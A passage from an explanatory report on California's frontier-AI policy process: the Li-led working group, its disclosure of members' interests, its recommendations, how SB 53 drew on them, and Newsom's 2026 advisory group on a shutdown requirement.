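This is a good answer to anyone who wanted to exclude founders, but it does not address Olle's objection that Li was leading the work after she had already taken a side. That objection would have applied even if Li had never started a company. It would also have ruled out Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had campaigned for the bill. A governor who excluded everyone with a known opinion would have had few prominent experts left.

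The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models could have reduced the suspicion by publishing its members' interests. When its leaders described their process in December 2024, they promised a draft, workshops and an open call for comments, but they did not say how they would handle members' ties to companies or funders.

Their final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, appeared in June 2025. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) list each contributor with a university or research institute, and say they name these organisations only for identification. Li appears under Stanford. Percy Liang and Song are listed among the senior advisers, without the companies they helped to found. Joseph Gonzalez, another senior adviser, was one of the first people to sign the letter asking Newsom to veto SB 1047.

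Six weeks later, Science published the article on evidence-based policy, with eight of the contributors among its authors. Its list of competing interests gave company ties for Li, Liang, Song and Cuéllar, who sat on the board of Inflection AI. California's list of contributors did not mention these ties. The report's writers probably knew that such omissions were controversial, because they cited the paper by Casper and colleagues that criticised some of the same people for leaving out their companies.

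They did disclose another kind of overlap. When they relied on a federal advisory committee's recommendation, they noted in a footnote that some of them had helped to write it. Without that note, readers might have counted one opinion twice. They could have added a similar note about the companies. The report also draws lessons from the oil industry, including that independent assessment helps to avoid conflicts of interest.

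The group did not ask public commenters about their interests either. Its form required only an email address, made name, employer and sector optional, and had no question about funding. The group received more than 60 responses, with at least a quarter each from universities, business and nonprofits. It promised not to publish the responses or attribute them to individuals. This may have encouraged frankness, but it prevented outsiders from seeing who had asked for what.

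Some respondents to the draft report published their comments. The AI Alliance, which had wanted SB 1047 vetoed, published *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group*. Staff at the Institute for Law & AI published the comments they had sent on liability and insurance in *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report* (Arnold, Bullock and colleagues, 2025).

The choice of reviewers did more to bring the camps together. Bengio and Lawrence Lessig, who wrote the letter supporting SB 1047 with two others, reviewed the draft, as did Ion Stoica, who had signed the veto letter. But reviewers only advise, and Li, as co-leader, and Gonzalez, as senior adviser, had more influence over the text. Bengio's agreement to review the draft suggests that he thought the group worth engaging with, but it doesn't show that he trusted its leaders.

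### What the group recommended

The report did not support or oppose any bill. It recommended that developers publish more about their data, security, testing and effects on the public, and that outside researchers have legal protection when they test models. It also recommended protecting employees who report dangers. Developers would have to report certain harmful incidents after releasing a model, and users could do so voluntarily. The group wanted to start with a short list of reportable harms, so that serious cases would not get lost among trivial ones.

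Several of the expert group's arguments were closer to those of SB 1047's supporters than Olle might have expected. Critics of that bill had complained that it dealt with hypothetical harms. The group answered that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive harm, and that good evidence includes theory, simulation and historical comparison. SiliconANGLE's *Report co-authored by Fei-Fei Li stresses need for AI regulations* (2025) emphasised the March draft's advice that lawmakers should anticipate risks nobody has yet conceived.

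The group relied on an international scientific report led by Bengio for its account of what AI could do and how it might cause harm. It also supported rules that produce evidence for later decisions, citing both Casper and colleagues and the article they had criticised.

Defenders of open-weight models could find support in the report too. The group advised policymakers to concentrate on "marginal risk", the risk that a model adds to what people could already do with older technology such as search engines. The critic of the bioweapons papers had complained that researchers failed to measure this. The group also advised against using the amount of training computation alone to decide which developers a law should cover, and thought it might work best as an easy first filter.

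Li called the final version an "important step" towards policies that serve the public interest while keeping pace with innovation, according to Bloomberg Tax's *California AI Panel Calls for More Disclosure From Developers* (2025). The group had strengthened its account of the dangers between March and June. In the June version, it said the evidence that AI adds to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons risks had grown even since the draft, and it cited companies' own safety tests.

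### How SB 53 used the report

Senator Scott Wiener built his second bill, SB 53, partly on this work. *What they are saying*, his press release after the legislature passed the bill, lists three provisions that drew on the group's recommendations. The bill required large developers to publish their safety plans and risk evaluations, with sensitive parts redacted, and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It also protected employees who revealed critical risks or violations. Newsom signed it in September 2025.

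The same release called Li the "godmother of AI", a nickname Nancy Pelosi had used in August 2024 when she cited Li against Wiener's first bill. Wiener was now using Li's reputation to promote his second. He may have come to trust her judgment, but he had reason to cite her either way, because she led the group the governor had chosen and the governor had not yet signed the bill.

Olle's side also changed its approach. Economic Security Action California, apparently the campaigning arm of her organisation, was one of SB 53's three sponsors. She had doubted that Li's group would produce anything meaningful, but a year later her allies were promoting a bill that Wiener said enacted the group's recommendations. Their support shows that they valued the result, but not that Olle had changed her mind about whether Li should have led the group.

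Russell also endorsed SB 53, praising the legislature and saying that AI companies faced fewer legal requirements than "sandwich shops". Clark Barrett, who co-directs Stanford's Center for AI Safety (a different body from the one that sponsored SB 1047), called the bill a positive step. Bruce Reed of Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns on children and technology, credited both Wiener and the working group.

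The supporters' disclosure habits had not changed much since 2024. The 2025 release introduced Russell as a Berkeley professor without mentioning Open Philanthropy, whose five-year grant to his research centre still had a few months to run.

### Researchers who kept writing together

Researchers' joint publications suggest that the two camps were never completely separate. The California report's bibliography lists a 2024 Science article on managing extreme risks from AI, whose authors include Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Russell and Song. It also lists a 2024 comment to the federal government on open-weight models. Hendrycks and Jaan Tallinn, who funds AI safety groups, signed that comment with Bommasani and Venkatasubramanian, one of the critics in Politico's 2023 investigation.

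Some of these partnerships continued after the veto. Bommasani and Hendrycks co-wrote a 2025 paper about access to AI systems. Bengio's international report, published early that year, lists Stephen Casper, Liang and Gaël Varoquaux as authors. Liang and Varoquaux were two of the five people whom Casper and colleagues accused of leaving out their companies. Casper could evidently work with them on a scientific summary and still object to how they had signed a policy article.

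The 2025 article in Science acknowledged Bengio for helpful discussion. In his paper, Bommasani thanked Li, Song and Russell, along with Jack Clark of Anthropic and Helen Toner, a policy researcher who had reviewed the California draft. He singled out Bengio for his role in connecting research with policy. Acknowledgements take little effort and don't imply agreement, but people seldom thank colleagues they think are corrupt.

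This record counts against the idea that the charges destroyed trust among leading researchers. It is weaker evidence that trust recovered, because some of these people had worked together before the fight and may have kept doing so. It also leaves out researchers who broke off contact with a colleague, because a bibliography lists only the papers that were written.

As a more lasting remedy, Bommasani also proposed that NeurIPS help researchers reach a consensus on AI policy, using the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as a model. The panel's experts must declare conflicts of interest at the start and can record their disagreements, and their reports go through several rounds of outside review. Bommasani acknowledged that NeurIPS depends heavily on AI companies for money and that several of its leaders have links to industry, but he thought it could manage these conflicts with the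 kind of rules it already uses for peer review.

Those rules would have required more openness than the California report he helped write. But they would not settle every dispute. Bommasani noted the criticism that the climate panel's search for agreement can lead it to play down extreme possibilities. AI experts also disagree most about extreme risks, so supporters of SB 1047 might have distrusted a consensus that left those risks out, even if nobody involved had a financial interest.

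Martin Casado of a16z conceded that investors like him should not drive the debate, and hoped that academics and technologists would inform policymakers instead. That would have made less difference than it seemed, because venture capitalists had funded some of those academics' companies, including Li's.

### A narrower bill or restored trust

People on both sides of the SB 1047 debate could support the expert group's principles, and many of that bill's supporters backed SB 53. The simplest explanation is that SB 53 left out the most disputed duties in SB 1047.

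| Duty or power | SB 1047 | Expert group's principles | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | Yes, redacted | Publish more about safety practices | Yes, redacted |
| Outside checks | Yearly audit | Third-party evaluation | No audit |
| Withhold a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | Not included | No |
| Build a full shutdown capability | Yes | Not included | No |
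| New liability when a model causes harm | Yes | Not included | No |

Casado had objected to SB 1047 mainly because it made developers liable, which he compared to policing people who write software. Li had objected to the liability and the shutdown rule. SB 53 contained neither, so these objections didn't apply to it, even if neither of them had changed any opinion since 2024.

The expert group also avoided the question of open-weight models, which had divided Li and Bengio most sharply. Many people who commented on its draft raised the benefits and risks of these models, but the group summarised their comments among topics outside its scope. The report would have been an obvious place for the two camps to try to settle their hardest disagreements if they had regained enough trust. But Newsom had asked for a report on frontier models in general, and the group had nine months to finish it,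 so it had practical reasons to leave the subject out.

Changes in the technology may also have mattered. By June 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic were reporting that their models might soon help novices with biological weapons. Those results could have changed the minds of researchers who had considered the dangers speculative in 2024, without making them trust the people who had warned them any more than before.

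SB 53, a narrower bill, made cooperation possible among many academics, but it had little effect on how companies and political officials treated each other's motives. Anthropic was the only major AI developer to endorse the bill, and OpenAI lobbied against it, saying it preferred uniform federal rules. The subpoena to Encode and Sacks's attack on Anthropic came only weeks after Newsom signed the law.

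The disputed duties have since returned. In September 2026 Newsom appointed a second group of advisers, which did not include Li, Chayes or Cuéllar. *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026) lists Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, who had reviewed the first group's draft, and Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study, who had co-written the Science article with Li. The others were Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who had advised the federal AI Safety Institute, and Jason Goldman, a former White House official who had worked at Google and Twitter.

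Newsom asked them to consider placing independent inspectors inside AI companies and requiring an emergency shutoff for frontier models. In November he published a broad set of recommendations, and LAist reported on the shutoff in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Two years earlier he had vetoed a bill that included a shutdown requirement. Anyone who drafts a new requirement will have to decide whether it covers copies of open-weight models that other people have downloaded, which Li and her critics argued about in 2024.
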